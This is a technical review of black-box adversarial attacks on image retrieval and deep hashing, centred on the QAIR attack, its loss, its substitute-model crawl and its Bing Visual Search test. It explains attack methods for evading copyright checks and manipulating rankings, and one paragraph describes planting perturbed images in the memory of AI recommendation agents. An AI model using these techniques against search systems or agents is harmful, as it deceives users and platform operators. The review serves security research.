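# Query-efficient black-box attacks on image retrieval and deep hashing

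## How image retrieval works and what an attacker can see

Image retrieval means finding the pictures in a large collection that are most similar to one the user supplies. Google Images and Bing Visual Search do this for the web. On shopping sites, a customer can photograph a lamp and get back similar lamps from the catalogue. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, so they are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are images with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes that a person would not notice but that can make a network treat the image as something else entirely.

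Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which assign a label to an image. A retrieval system instead returns a list of images. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights or gradients and often has only this list to work with. Getting each list requires a query, and queries take time, cost money and attract attention, so much of the research on these attacks tries to learn more from each query.

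### From a picture to a list

A retrieval system consists of a network f and a gallery, the database of images it searches. The network turns an image x into an embedding f(x), a vector of numbers, and maps similar images to nearby vectors. The operator can run the gallery through the network in advance and store the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the same network, computes its distance to every stored vector, sorts the gallery by distance and returns the K nearest images. The user sees this top-K list but none of the images ranked below it.

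*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared Euclidean distance, ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖². *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) ranks by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both rules produce the same order for vectors of length one, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

The network learns its embedding from comparisons. A common training step takes a triplet of images: an anchor q, a positive p that resembles it (another photo of the same product, say) and a negative n that does not. The triplet loss is

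L = max(0, β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)),

where d is the distance between embeddings and β a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.2, a positive at distance 0.5 and a negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to draw the positive in and push the negative away. An attacker can run the same procedure backwards. The weights now stay fixed, the image becomes the thing to adjust, and the two distances trade places in the formula, so that near images drift off and far ones come close. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, used this inversion, along with a variant that attacks the whole ranking, to compute a single perturbation that works on almost any image. With full access to the network they cut standard retrieval scores by at least half on photographs of buildings in Oxford and Paris.

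### Deep hashing

Comparing a query with millions of long vectors takes a lot of memory and time. Deep hashing shrinks each vector to a short binary code. The network has K outputs, and the sign function turns each into +1 or −1, so an image x becomes a K-bit code h(x). (This K is the code length, not the K of the top-K list.) A 64-bit code takes up 8 bytes, while an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes up 2,048. *Deep Hashing with Semantic Hash Centers for Image Retrieval* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) points out that computers can also compare two codes very fast with XOR, a hardware operation that marks the positions where they differ. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) lists uses besides image search, including tracking people across cameras, medical imaging and face recognition.

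The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. Papers on attacks usually write it with an inner product, which multiplies two codes position by position and adds up the results. Where the codes agree, the product is +1, and where they disagree it is −1. If d of the K positions disagree, the sum is (K − d) − d = K − 2d. Solving for d gives the formula in Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You to See*:

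Hamming distance = (K − inner product) / 2.

Suppose a query has the 8-bit code 10110010, writing 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. Gallery image A has the code 10010110, which differs from the query's in the third and sixth bits. The other six bits agree, so the inner product is 6 − 2 = 4 and the distance is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Image B has the code 00001011, which agrees with the query's in only three bits, so the inner product is 3 − 5 = −2 and the distance is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Some systems sort the gallery by this distance and return the first K images as before. Others return every image whose distance is at most a retrieval threshold. With a threshold of 2, the system returns A but not B.

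Suppose the network's first output for the query, before the sign function, was 0.9 and its eighth was −0.05. An attacker who lowers the first output to 0.3 doesn't change the hash code, because the sign is still positive, but raising the eighth to +0.05 flips a bit. The distance to A then rises to 3, and A drops out of the results.

This all-or-nothing behaviour also makes the networks harder to train. As Bauer, Riess and colleagues explain in *DSCH-Loss* (2026), the sign function has a gradient of zero everywhere except at zero, where the gradient is undefined, so gradient descent cannot pass through it. Networks are therefore usually trained on outputs that are only nearly binary. *HashNet* (2017) starts with a smoothed version of the function and sharpens it as training goes on. Attackers who have the model use a similar approach. Xiao and Wang work on the outputs just before the sign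 function rather than on the bits.

These semantic codes group different pictures of the same kind of thing. They differ from perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which are used to detect known illegal images. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) examines perceptual hashes.

### What an attacker can change, and why

Some attackers control the query, while others can add an image to the gallery, which is easy wherever users upload the content or a crawler gathers it from the web. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, treat the two routes as symmetric, and either can raise or lower an image's rank. A seller might perturb a product photo to raise its rank in other people's searches, or perturb a competitor's photo to lower its rank. A dishonest advertising firm that sits between customer and shop might perturb the customer's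 query photo before it reaches the search engine.

A perturbed query affects one search, while an image planted in the gallery can appear in the results of thousands. Zhang, Suya and their co-authors perturbed a single image, using the model's gradients and 100 sample queries, and added it to a gallery of 5,000 images searched by caption. It ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for 102. In hashing systems the two attacks are nearly equivalent because Hamming distance is symmetric, so an image that retrieves a target will also come up when someone searches with the target.

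Attackers also have different goals for the returned list. The simplest is to remove the correct results, whatever replaces them. In QAIR, no image from the original top K may appear in the new top K. A less conspicuous attack keeps the same products on the page but reorders them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, argue that this is worthwhile because sales depend on clicks, and clicks depend heavily on position. An attacker may also want the list to include images chosen in advance, such as those of a particular class. *DiffHash* (2025) divides attacks on deep hashing into targeted ones, which have this last goal, and untargeted ones. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) found that targeted attacks work better when they steer the hash code itself rather than the features in the layer before it.

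Changing one result's rank without disturbing the others is hard. An attacker who perturbs a picture of a lamp to demote one rival lamp may fill the results page with shelves and toasters, which a customer would notice. The first of the two Zhou papers therefore adds a penalty that keeps the other top results in place.

The QAIR paper's main example of a motive is evading a copyright check. A platform protects graphic designs by searching its database for close matches to each new submission, and a plagiarist perturbs a copied design so that the original does not come up. Xiao and Wang imagine advertisers who get free exposure by planting images that turn up in ordinary searches, and political operatives who attach racist or violent pictures to an opponent's banners. Zhang and colleagues add spam and sabotage of a search service. The papers present these as plausible scenarios rather than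 reported incidents, but a similar incentive already exists on music platforms, which struggle with people who game them to promote their own songs.

### What the system gives away

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its gradients exactly. Commercial operators keep their weights private, but Zhang and colleagues note that many retrieval systems run on public models such as CLIP, a widely used network for images and text. Secrecy protects those systems much less.

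Apart from its weights, the most useful information a system can reveal to an attacker is an image's embedding or hash code, or the similarity score between two images. The attacker then knows exactly how far each attempt has moved the image's representation. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who queries a commercial embedding service directly, and they allow 100,000 queries. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *BACH*, assume that the attacker can read the target model's hash codes. This is more access than a public search page gives, since it shows images but not their hash codes. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* describes deployed hashing systems as strict black boxes.

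An attacker who sees only a ranked list learns less than one who also sees similarity scores. JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, is a typical example. It accepts an uploaded photo and returns the 50 most similar products, and at the time of the reordering experiments it allowed each user 500 queries a day. Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker on such a service can't see gradients, similarity scores or any results below the cut-off, and can't freely send queries in bulk, because the operator may mistake them for an attempt to overload the server. At 500 queries a day, an attack that needs 100,000 would take 200 days from one account.

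If the results are unordered, the attacker learns only which images are in the list, but can still count how many of the original results remain. The least informative signal is a yes or no on whether the attempt succeeded.

Attacks are named after the signal they use. A score-based attack uses a graded number, which the system may return or the attacker may compute from the output, so an attacker who sees only a ranked list can still run one. A decision-based attack uses only success or failure. A transfer attack needs neither signal to compute the perturbation, because the attacker computes it on a substitute model they own and then tries it on the target.

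### Estimating a gradient from queries

All these attacks need a rule for what counts as a small change. The usual one is the l-infinity constraint. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the perturbation δ must satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget ε, and x + δ must remain a valid image. The QAIR experiments set ε to 0.05, or about 12 steps on the common scale from 0 to 255. The attack on JD SnapShop used budgets of only one or two steps, because anything larger tended to knock the chosen products off the page. The constraint says nothing about how many pixels change, and typically nearly all of them do.

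Within this budget the attacker wants to lower some loss L that is high while the attack is failing and low once it works. With the weights in hand, the standard method is projected gradient descent: compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, move every pixel a small step α against it, clip the result back into the budget, and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. The basic recipe, random gradient-free estimation, adds a little random noise to the image and watches what happens to the loss:

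g = [L(x + σu) − L(x)] / σ · u, averaged over q random directions u.

Here u is a random vector with one entry for each pixel value, and σ sets the size of the trial step. Suppose L(x) is 0.80 and a trial with σ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.78. The bracket divided by σ is −0.2, so g is −0.2u, and moving against g means moving along u, the direction that lowered the loss. If the trial had raised the loss, the image would move in the opposite direction.

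This estimate works because, for small σ, the bracket is roughly σ times the component of the true gradient along u. If the entries of u are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average over many directions approaches the gradient. It takes many directions because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. With q directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly the square root of q/150,528, or about 0.02 for 50 directions. Each step takes about q + 1 queries. Zhang and colleagues use 50 directions per step in BACH, so 500 queries would allow nine steps. Li and colleagues use a single direction per step in QAIR and rely on choosing it well. Much of the progress in query efficiency comes from choosing u less randomly.

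The recipe also assumes that the attacker can measure L. When a classifier reports its confidence, the attacker can use that number directly. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.930 to 0.928, the change helped. A list of pictures contains no such number. Most small changes to the query return exactly the same list, and then two or three images change places at once, so any loss computed from the list is flat in most places, with sudden steps. Where it is flat, the bracket is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the query. This limits how small σ can be, because a shorter trial step approximates the gradient better in theory but more often returns an identical list in practice.

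Li, Ji and colleagues thought in 2018 that the ranking list offered too little guidance for approximating a gradient, so they trained a substitute model instead. This turned out to be too pessimistic, as QAIR later built a loss by hand from the overlap between the old and new lists. Hash codes make this easier, because a Hamming distance is already a number and can change by one bit while the visible list stays the same. But it is a whole number, so small enough changes to the image don't affect it.

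### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that meet the attack's stated goal within its budgets. In the QAIR experiments, an attack succeeds only if none of the original top 16 images remains in the new top 16, so replacing 15 of them is a failure. Xiao and Wang count an attack as successful when it retrieves enough images of the target class, such as ten. An attack that plants an image succeeds if the image appears in the top K results of someone's search. Because these goals differ, an attack that scores 90% under one definition may score very differently under another.

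Recall@K is the share of queries for which at least one correct image appears in the top K results, and an attack tries to lower it. It rises with K. Without an attack, the model in the QAIR paper scores 0.61 at K = 1 and 0.99 at K = 32 on a benchmark of bird photographs. Zhang, Suya and their co-authors instead define recall@K as the average share of a query's relevant images that appear in the top K. If two of a query's five relevant images appear, the query scores 1 under the first definition and 0.4 under the second.

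Recall@K uses true labels and the QAIR success rate does not, so the two can give different results. If an attack swaps sixteen photos of one bird species for sixteen other photos of the same species, it counts as a complete success under the overlap rule, but recall does not change and a user looking for that species would not notice anything wrong.

Papers on hashing tend to report mean average precision (mAP), which takes the order of the results into account. For each relevant image in a query's results, one computes the share of images up to and including it that are relevant. The average of these shares is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries. If the relevant images in a list of four are first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If an attack moves them to third and fourth place, the shares become 1/3 and 1/2, and the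 average precision drops to 0.42. Over a whole gallery, the score rarely reaches zero. If a tenth of the images are relevant to every query, even a random order scores about 0.1, so an attack that lowers mAP to that level has made the ranking essentially no better than random.

Comparing mAP across papers is risky. Bauer and colleagues found cut-offs ranging from the top 50 results to the top 5,000, and some papers use no cut-off. Hashing also produces ties. A 64-bit code allows only 65 different distances, so thousands of images in their larger gallery of 193,734 must tie, and the order within a tie is arbitrary. In one of their examples, three orderings of the same tied results score from 0.542 to 0.830, while a version of the formula that allows for ties gives 0.691 for all three. They add that the discrepancy is small when the gallery has been shuffled beforehand, so a large drop in mAP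 under attack is probably real, though a difference of a few points between two papers may only reflect how each calculated mAP.

The last figure, the average number of queries, measures an attack's efficiency, and it depends on whether failed attacks are included. The QAIR averages include them, and each failed attack uses the maximum number of queries allowed. Averaging over successes alone would make an attack look too efficient if it needs few queries on easy images and fails on the rest. Some attacks also use queries to build a substitute model before they attack the first image, and those should also count toward the query budget.

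## QAIR: removing all of the original top results

In 2021, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented QAIR (Query-based Attack against Image Retrieval) as the first query-based attack on image retrieval. The attacker sees only a ranked list of pictures, without similarity scores, labels, weights or training data. QAIR is still a score-based attack because it uses a formula to turn two ranked lists into a graded number. It also trains a copy of the target network on the target's search results and uses the copy to find promising directions in which to change the image.

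### The goal

For an image x, write Top(x) for the set of the first K results. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

Top(x) ∩ Top(x + δ) = ∅, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The top results for the perturbed image must not include any of the top results for the original image. In the copyright example, the platform's check of the perturbed design then returns none of the designs it would have returned for an exact copy, so the original design can't appear. This condition treats the original results as correct, so the attacker needs no labels. If those results were poor, replacing them does little harm.

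An attacker could use this condition as a yes-or-no test and search for a perturbation that passes. Li and colleagues argue that such a search takes very many queries because the answer changes abruptly from no to yes. In their comparison, they allowed each decision-based attack 10,000 queries per image and their own attack 200.

### Turning two lists into a number

The obvious graded measure is the share of the original K results that are still in the list. Li and colleagues call this the count-based loss. It ignores which images are left and where they now stand. Their relevance-based loss takes both into account. Each position i gets a weight

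wᵢ = (2^(K−i) − 1) / S,

where S is the sum of 2^(K−i) − 1 over all K positions. The form comes from NDCG, a standard score for search results that gives the top places most of the credit. The loss is

L = Σ wᵢ · wⱼ,

summed over every original image that is still in the list, where i is its old position and j its new one. Images that have left the list add nothing.

With K = 4, the numerators are 7, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 11, so the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. Before the attack, the original results a1 to a4 are each in their own place, so the loss starts at (49 + 9 + 1 + 0)/121 = 59/121, or about 0.49. If a perturbed query returns a new image, then a1, then another new image, then a3, the loss changes. Result a1 has moved from place 1 to place 2 and adds 7/11 × 3/11 = 21/121. Result a3 has moved from place 3 to place 4 and adds 1/11 × 0 = 0. The loss is now 21/121, or about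 0.17, while the count-based loss is 0.5 because two of the four original images remain. The table compares the two losses on this list and others, with n for any new image.

| New list | Originals left | Count-based loss | Relevance-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4 | 4 | 1 | 59/121 = 0.49 |
| a2, a1, a3, a4 | 4 | 1 | 43/121 = 0.36 |
| n, a1, n, a3 | 2 | 0.5 | 21/121 = 0.17 |
| a4, n, n, a1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
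| n, n, n, n | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the relevance-based loss is better for estimating a gradient. When the first two results swap places, the count stays at 1 and the attacker learns nothing from the query, but the relevance-based loss drops by more than a quarter. A loss computed from a list is flat in most places, but the relevance-based loss has shorter flat stretches. Li and colleagues plotted both losses around an image and found that the relevance-based loss reached zero with a smaller perturbation.

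The fourth row shows a flaw. Position K has weight zero, so an image that starts there adds nothing to the loss wherever it goes, and neither does any image that drops to that position. The loss can therefore reach zero with up to two of the original images still in the list. In the paper's three-image example, Li and colleagues say that a new list with a1 on top should have a greater loss than one with a3 on top. It does, but with K = 3 the weights are 3/4, 1/4 and 0, so the list with a3 on top already has zero loss, although its first result is one of the three original images. Using 2^(K−i+1) − 1 instead would fix this by giving the last position a small positive weight.

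The flaw could lower the success rates, because once the loss reaches zero, nothing guides the attack towards removing any original top results that remain. It does not inflate the rates, because Li and colleagues counted successes by the overlap itself.

The experiments may also have used a slightly different loss from the one in the formula. Beside a picture of one attack in progress, Li and colleagues print the losses 1, 0.9474, 0.8246, 0.5614, 0.0175 and 0. With the product of two weights, the loss would start well below 1. The printed values exactly match a simpler rule, in which K is 6 and each surviving image counts its own weight once. The weights then have numerators 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, which sum to 57, and the losses are 57/57, 54/57, 47/57, 32/57, 1/57 and 0. On this reading, the fourth result left the list first, followed by the third, second, first and fifth. The sixth has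 no weight under this rule either. Anyone who reimplements QAIR will have to choose between the two versions. The simpler one lacks the advantage shown in the table's second row, because it ignores changes of order among the images that remain. When the first two results swap places, its loss stays at 1, as the count-based loss does.

### Copying the target through its own search results

A ranked list also provides training data. If the target system returns image A in third place and image B in eightieth, its network places A closer to the query than B. The query, A and B therefore form the anchor, positive and negative of a triplet like those used to train retrieval networks, with the target's ranking replacing human labels.

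Li and colleagues collect such lists by crawling the gallery. The attacker submits an arbitrary picture and receives 1,000 results. The attacker then picks ten of them at even intervals down the list and submits each one. Picking ten from each new list gives 100 more queries, and another round gives 1,000, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. The attacker spaces the picks evenly because the top ten results would all resemble the query and keep the crawl in a small part of the gallery.

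The attacker then trains a substitute model s to put images in the same order as the target. For every pair in which image i ranks above image j in the list for x, the training loss is

max(0, d(x, xᵢ) − d(x, xⱼ) + 0.05),

where d is the squared distance between the substitute's embeddings. One list of 1,000 images contains 499,500 such pairs. The default substitute was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and its architecture differed from the target's. The attacker never needs the target's original training set, which earlier transfer attacks on retrieval usually relied on.

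The crawl needs long lists. JD SnapShop returns 50 products per search, and ten evenly spaced picks from 50 near matches would be much more alike than ten from 1,000. Li and colleagues used lists of 1,000 in all their crawls, so their results don't show how well the copy would work on a service that returns so few products.

### One round of the attack

Once the substitute is trained, the attack on an image repeats four steps until none of the original top results are returned or the query budget runs out.

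1. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute, starting from the current image. It pushes the image's embedding away from the weighted average of the embeddings of the original top K, and it yields a direction u.
2. The attacker sends the target a trial image, x + σu, and computes the loss from the list that comes back.
3. If the loss fell, every pixel moves by 0.01 along u, and if it rose, against u. The attacker clips the result to the perturbation budget, rounds it to valid pixel values and sends it to the target.
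4. If the new image has the same loss as the previous one, the attacker doubles σ, so that the next trial reaches further.

Each round takes two queries, so a limit of 200 allows 100 rounds. The fourth step deals with the flat stretches. When a trial returns an identical list, the attacker leaves the image unchanged and tries a longer step in the same direction. The algorithm doesn't clip the trial images, so some of the pictures sent to the target may exceed the perturbation budget.

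QAIR computes the direction u with a method from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). At each step, it multiplies the running total of earlier gradients by 0.9 and adds the new gradient. This total is steadier than any single gradient and less likely to lead the attack into a poor local maximum. It also helps the image fool a second network, because directions that persist over many steps are less likely to be specific to the substitute.

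The published formulas contain a sign error. They add the estimated gradient to the image, which would raise the loss the attack is supposed to lower. The attacker has to subtract the gradient, as in the third step above.

QAIR tries one direction per round and uses only the sign of the result. The target's answers therefore determine only whether the image moves forwards along u, backwards or not at all. Everything else about the perturbation comes from the substitute. This explains how so few queries can be enough, and why the attack can do little to compensate when the substitute is wrong.

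A result about classifiers gives this choice some theoretical support. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, drew random directions that lean towards a substitute's gradient and worked out how strong the lean should be. Let α be the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the true one, D the number of pixel values and q the number of directions tried per step. The best estimate uses the substitute's gradient alone once α² reaches

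(2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2).

With q = 1 this is 1/D, which is also the average squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient. So an attacker who tries only one direction should use the substitute's if it aligns with the gradient better than a random direction does on average. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a cosine of 0.0026 is enough, and even with 50 directions the threshold is only about 0.026. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which a ranked list doesn't provide, so it applies to QAIR only loosely.

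Li and colleagues say they follow the Learnable Black-Box Attack, which *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) introduced for classifiers. That method also alternates between using a substitute and querying the target, but it keeps improving the substitute with the target's responses during the attack, whereas QAIR does not change its substitute after the crawl.

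### Results on birds, products and clothes

Li and colleagues tested QAIR on three public datasets. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Stanford Online Products (SOP) has about 120,000 photographs of some 23,000 products sold on eBay, and In-Shop has 54,642 photographs of 11,735 items from the clothing chain Forever 21. The target model was trained on half of each dataset's classes, and the attacked images came from the other half. K was 16, ε was 0.05 and the limit was 200 queries per image, not counting the crawl.

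| Dataset | Images attacked | Attack success rate | Average queries | Recall@1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 100 | 0.69 | 93 | 0.61, 0.16 |
| SOP | 250 | 0.904 | 35 | 0.724, 0.016 |
| In-Shop | 250 | 0.916 | 35 | 0.642, 0.008 |

Failed attacks use all 200 queries, but successful ones tended to finish much earlier, after roughly 45 queries on CUB-200, 18 on SOP and 20 on In-Shop. On the two shopping datasets, that is about nine or ten rounds. Each round moves a pixel by 0.01, so five rounds in the same direction reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

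Extra queries help very little. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 200 to 1,000 queries, the success rate rose from 0.69 to 0.73 on CUB-200, from 0.904 to 0.920 on SOP and from 0.916 to 0.924 on In-Shop. The average number of queries roughly tripled, mostly because failed attacks now ran for 1,000 queries. Li and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fixed substitute model. If it gives the wrong attack direction for an image, extra queries can't correct it.

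Bird photographs are harder to attack than product photographs. The test half of CUB-200 has 5,924 photographs of 100 species, or about 59 of each, while SOP has about five of each product. When a perturbation pushes the first 16 photographs of a species out of the results, dozens of others can replace them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail in practice when the gallery holds many relevant images, even if it has replaced the whole top K. This happened often on the CUB-200 bird dataset, where Recall@16 was still 0.56 after the attack, meaning that 56 of the 100 queries returned at least one bird of the right species in the first 16 results. Only 31 attacks had failed, so at least 25 of the 69 successful ones, more than a third, left a correct bird in the results. On SOP, Recall@10 fell from 0.816 to 0.064, so the replacements there were different products.

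If the platform's gallery holds one copy of the original design, the plagiarist only needs to remove that copy from the results list. But if the gallery holds fifty slightly different versions, removing sixteen of them may achieve nothing.

The attack also worked on other targets. Li and colleagues trained two architectures, BN-Inception and DenseNet-121, with four training losses each. On CUB-200, seven of the eight combinations gave success rates between 0.64 and 0.72. The eighth, a DenseNet-121 trained with a scheme that selects difficult triplets, gave only 0.27, but its Recall@1 fell from 0.66 to 0.12, about as far as the others'. Li and colleagues don't explain this. The attack may have often left an original image low in the list, where the loss gives the least weight. That would count as a failure without affecting Recall@1. The same combination gave success rates of 0.97 on both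 SOP and In-Shop, so the scheme does not seem to offer much protection.

They also ran QAIR against defended models, where it again did better than the decision-based attacks.

### What the loss and the substitute each add

Li and colleagues ran weaker versions of the attack to see which parts matter. The simplest uses the count-based loss and random directions. The next takes its directions from a publicly available network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so it needs no crawl. The third uses the substitute from the crawl, and the full attack adds the relevance-based loss. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries.

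| Loss | Source of directions | CUB-200 | SOP | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Random | 0.01, 199 | 0.48, 113 | 0.31, 147 |
| Count-based | ImageNet network | 0.32, 152 | 0.812, 60 | 0.784, 65 |
| Count-based | Crawled substitute | 0.37, 142 | 0.836, 51 | 0.844, 50 |
| Relevance-based | Crawled substitute | 0.69, 93 | 0.904, 35 | 0.916, 35 |

Random directions almost never work on bird images, but they succeed on nearly half of the SOP images within 200 queries. This success depends as much on the images as on the attack. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so if 100 such trials are enough to remove an image's original top results, the image must already have been close to losing them.

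On the shopping datasets, the largest gain comes from using any reasonable network to supply directions. The freely available ImageNet network raises the success rate by 33 points on SOP and 47 on In-Shop. Replacing it with the crawled substitute adds only two more points on SOP, six on In-Shop and five on CUB-200. The relevance-based loss matters most on CUB-200, the bird dataset, where it nearly doubles the success rate. Many of the 16 original results there show the same species and are close together, so taking their rank into account provides more information.

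Li and colleagues give no benchmark result for the relevance-based loss with the ImageNet network, so it is unclear how much the crawl contributes when the attack uses the better loss. The gap could be smaller or larger than the two to six points above.

The substitute's architecture makes a moderate difference. On CUB-200, success rates ranged from 0.54 with VGG-16, an older and simpler design, to 0.73 with DenseNet-121. Three sizes of ResNet gave 0.65 to 0.70. Larger crawls made the attack stronger in tests with 156 to 8,421 queries.

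### What the crawl costs

The average of 35 queries excludes the crawl, which takes 1,111 queries. Li and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because one substitute serves for every image the attacker wants to perturb. Over 1,000 images, the crawl adds about one query per image. Their own tests used fewer images, so it adds more. On SOP, with 250 images, it adds 4.4 queries per image, for a total of about 40. On CUB-200, with 100 images, it adds 11, for a total of about 104.

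A plagiarist with a single design would need nearly 1,150 queries in total. On a service that allows 500 queries a day, the crawl alone would take more than two days from one account. Such an attacker would do better to use the ImageNet network. Going by the count-based results, the crawled substitute saves between 9 and 15 queries per image compared with the ImageNet one, so crawling reduces the total number of queries only after about 75 to 125 images. It suits someone who attacks the same system repeatedly, such as a seller with a large catalogue.

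The crawl may also have been easier in the experiments than in practice. If the 5,924 test photographs of CUB-200 also served as the gallery, as is standard on that benchmark, a single list of 1,000 results would show about a sixth of it. The crawl would then have covered the neighbourhood of almost every attacked image. On a web-scale gallery, 1,111 queries can retrieve only a tiny fraction of the images.

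### How much the queries add to plain transfer

An attacker with a substitute model could also make a plain transfer attack. Li and colleagues compared QAIR with three such attacks on CUB-200: the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step; the basic iterative method, which takes several; and the momentum method, which adds momentum to the iterative steps.

| Attack on CUB-200 | Recall@1 | Recall@16 | Recall@32 |
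|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Momentum method | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| QAIR | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Measured by recall, QAIR's queries add very little over transfer with momentum. The momentum method lowers Recall@1 from 0.61 to 0.20, and QAIR lowers it to 0.16 with 93 queries per image, a difference of four of the 100 bird images tested. At Recall@32, the momentum method does better by one image.

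However, the comparison doesn't measure QAIR's goal of removing all the original top results, because Li and colleagues report no overlap-based success rate for the transfer attacks. Queries might matter more for that goal, since an attacker has to keep going until all 16 results are gone, and a transfer attacker can't tell whether any are left. They also report no transfer results on SOP and In-Shop, where QAIR does best. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that, on birds, most of the damage to recall comes from the substitute model.

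*Visual Inception* (2026) attacks AI agents that recommend products, by planting images in their memory. Its transfer attack, which computed perturbations on several substitutes at once, succeeded 71.3% of the time without any queries, while a score-based attack with 1,000 queries succeeded 58.3% of the time. The two figures come from separate test protocols, and the score-based attack estimated its gradients from queries alone, so it resembles QAIR's weakest version more than the full attack. Still, the result fits the pattern in the QAIR results, where good substitutes helped more than extra queries.

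### The test on Bing Visual Search

In the best-known result, Li and colleagues used 1,000 random ImageNet images to attack Bing Visual Search through its API, the only one they found that allowed automatic queries. The attack succeeded on 98% of the images with an average of 33 queries. If the 20 failures each used all 200 queries, the successes averaged about 30.

The paper's supplement shows that the set-up for Bing differed from the benchmarks. Li and colleagues raised K to 100 because Bing's index holds thousands of images similar to any given photograph. This makes the goal stricter, as all of the first 100 results have to go. They also doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1, or about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which makes the attack easier. They took the directions from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet instead of crawling to build a substitute, so the average of 33 queries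 per image is the full count. The result therefore demonstrates the loss and the use of a ready-made network, but not the recursive crawl.

The 98% success rate is hard to interpret. The test pictures came from the same collection that the substitute was trained on, which probably made its directions better than they would be for pictures from elsewhere. Success again meant only that the new list did not overlap with the original. With thousands of similar images in the index, 100 results can be replaced by 100 others that are just as relevant. Li and colleagues show examples in which the new results are clearly unrelated to the query, but also one in which they are still relevant even though the attack counted as a success. They do not report how often each outcome occurred, or include a control with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how easily Bing's list changes without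 an attack.

Li and colleagues also warn that a perturbed image might stop working after a few days because Bing updated its engine often. Nobody can now repeat the test in its original form, since Microsoft set 11 August 2025 as the date for shutting down its Bing Search APIs. According to Microsoft's *What is the Bing Visual Search API?*, applications could call the API only in response to a user's search or an action that could reasonably be taken as one. A loop submitting 200 slightly different copies of the same picture would hardly meet that condition, so the terms would have been an obstacle even while the API was available.

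### The networks behind the 2021 figures

All the benchmark results come from convolutional networks that were already several years old in 2021. BN-Inception, the main target, was then a standard choice for comparing retrieval methods, and *CouCE* (2026) still evaluates a new training method on it, along with ResNet-50. But the most accurate systems now use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. *Learning to Align Generative Appearance Priors for Fine-grained Image Retrieval* (2026) uses one to reach a Recall@1 of 89.1% on CUB-200 and 88.4% on SOP, compared with 61% and 72.4% for QAIR's targets.

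Higher accuracy on ordinary images does not show whether a network is harder or easier to attack, so the 2021 success rates are a poor guide to these newer systems. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, ran tens of thousands of training runs and recommend starting from DINOv2, a public general-purpose image network that did better than various ResNets. On CUB-200, it retrieved about as well without further training as with it. If an operator deploys such a network unchanged, the attacker can download its exact weights for free and use them as the substitute, without the crawl.

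## Decision-based attacks and DAIR

QAIR needs few queries partly because it uses the order of the returned list, but some attackers never see a list. A platform that checks uploaded designs for copies may accept or refuse each one without giving further details, so a plagiarist learns only whether the attempt worked. Decision-based attacks require no other feedback. Researchers developed them for classifiers that reveal only their top label, and an attacker can use them on any retrieval system by reducing each list to a yes or no.

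### A step function with no slope

Let φ(x′) be 1 if the attack succeeds on the image x′ and −1 if it fails. For retrieval, success means that none of the original top K results remains. φ is −1 for every image close to the original. Random gradient-free estimation uses the difference φ(x + σu) − φ(x), which is −1 − (−1) = 0 in this region, so the estimate gives no search direction. φ is also the same for a perturbation that has removed fifteen of sixteen results as for one that has removed none.

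The function is constant except for a jump at the boundary between failure and success, so decision-based attacks start from an image that already succeeds, such as an unrelated photograph or the original with heavy noise added. The attacker then makes this image look more and more like the original while checking that it still succeeds. The perturbation starts far above the budget and shrinks, whereas QAIR's starts at zero and never exceeds the budget.

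The first decision-based attack on classifiers, the Boundary Attack of 2017, took random steps along the decision boundary. It wasted many queries because it discarded every step that failed.

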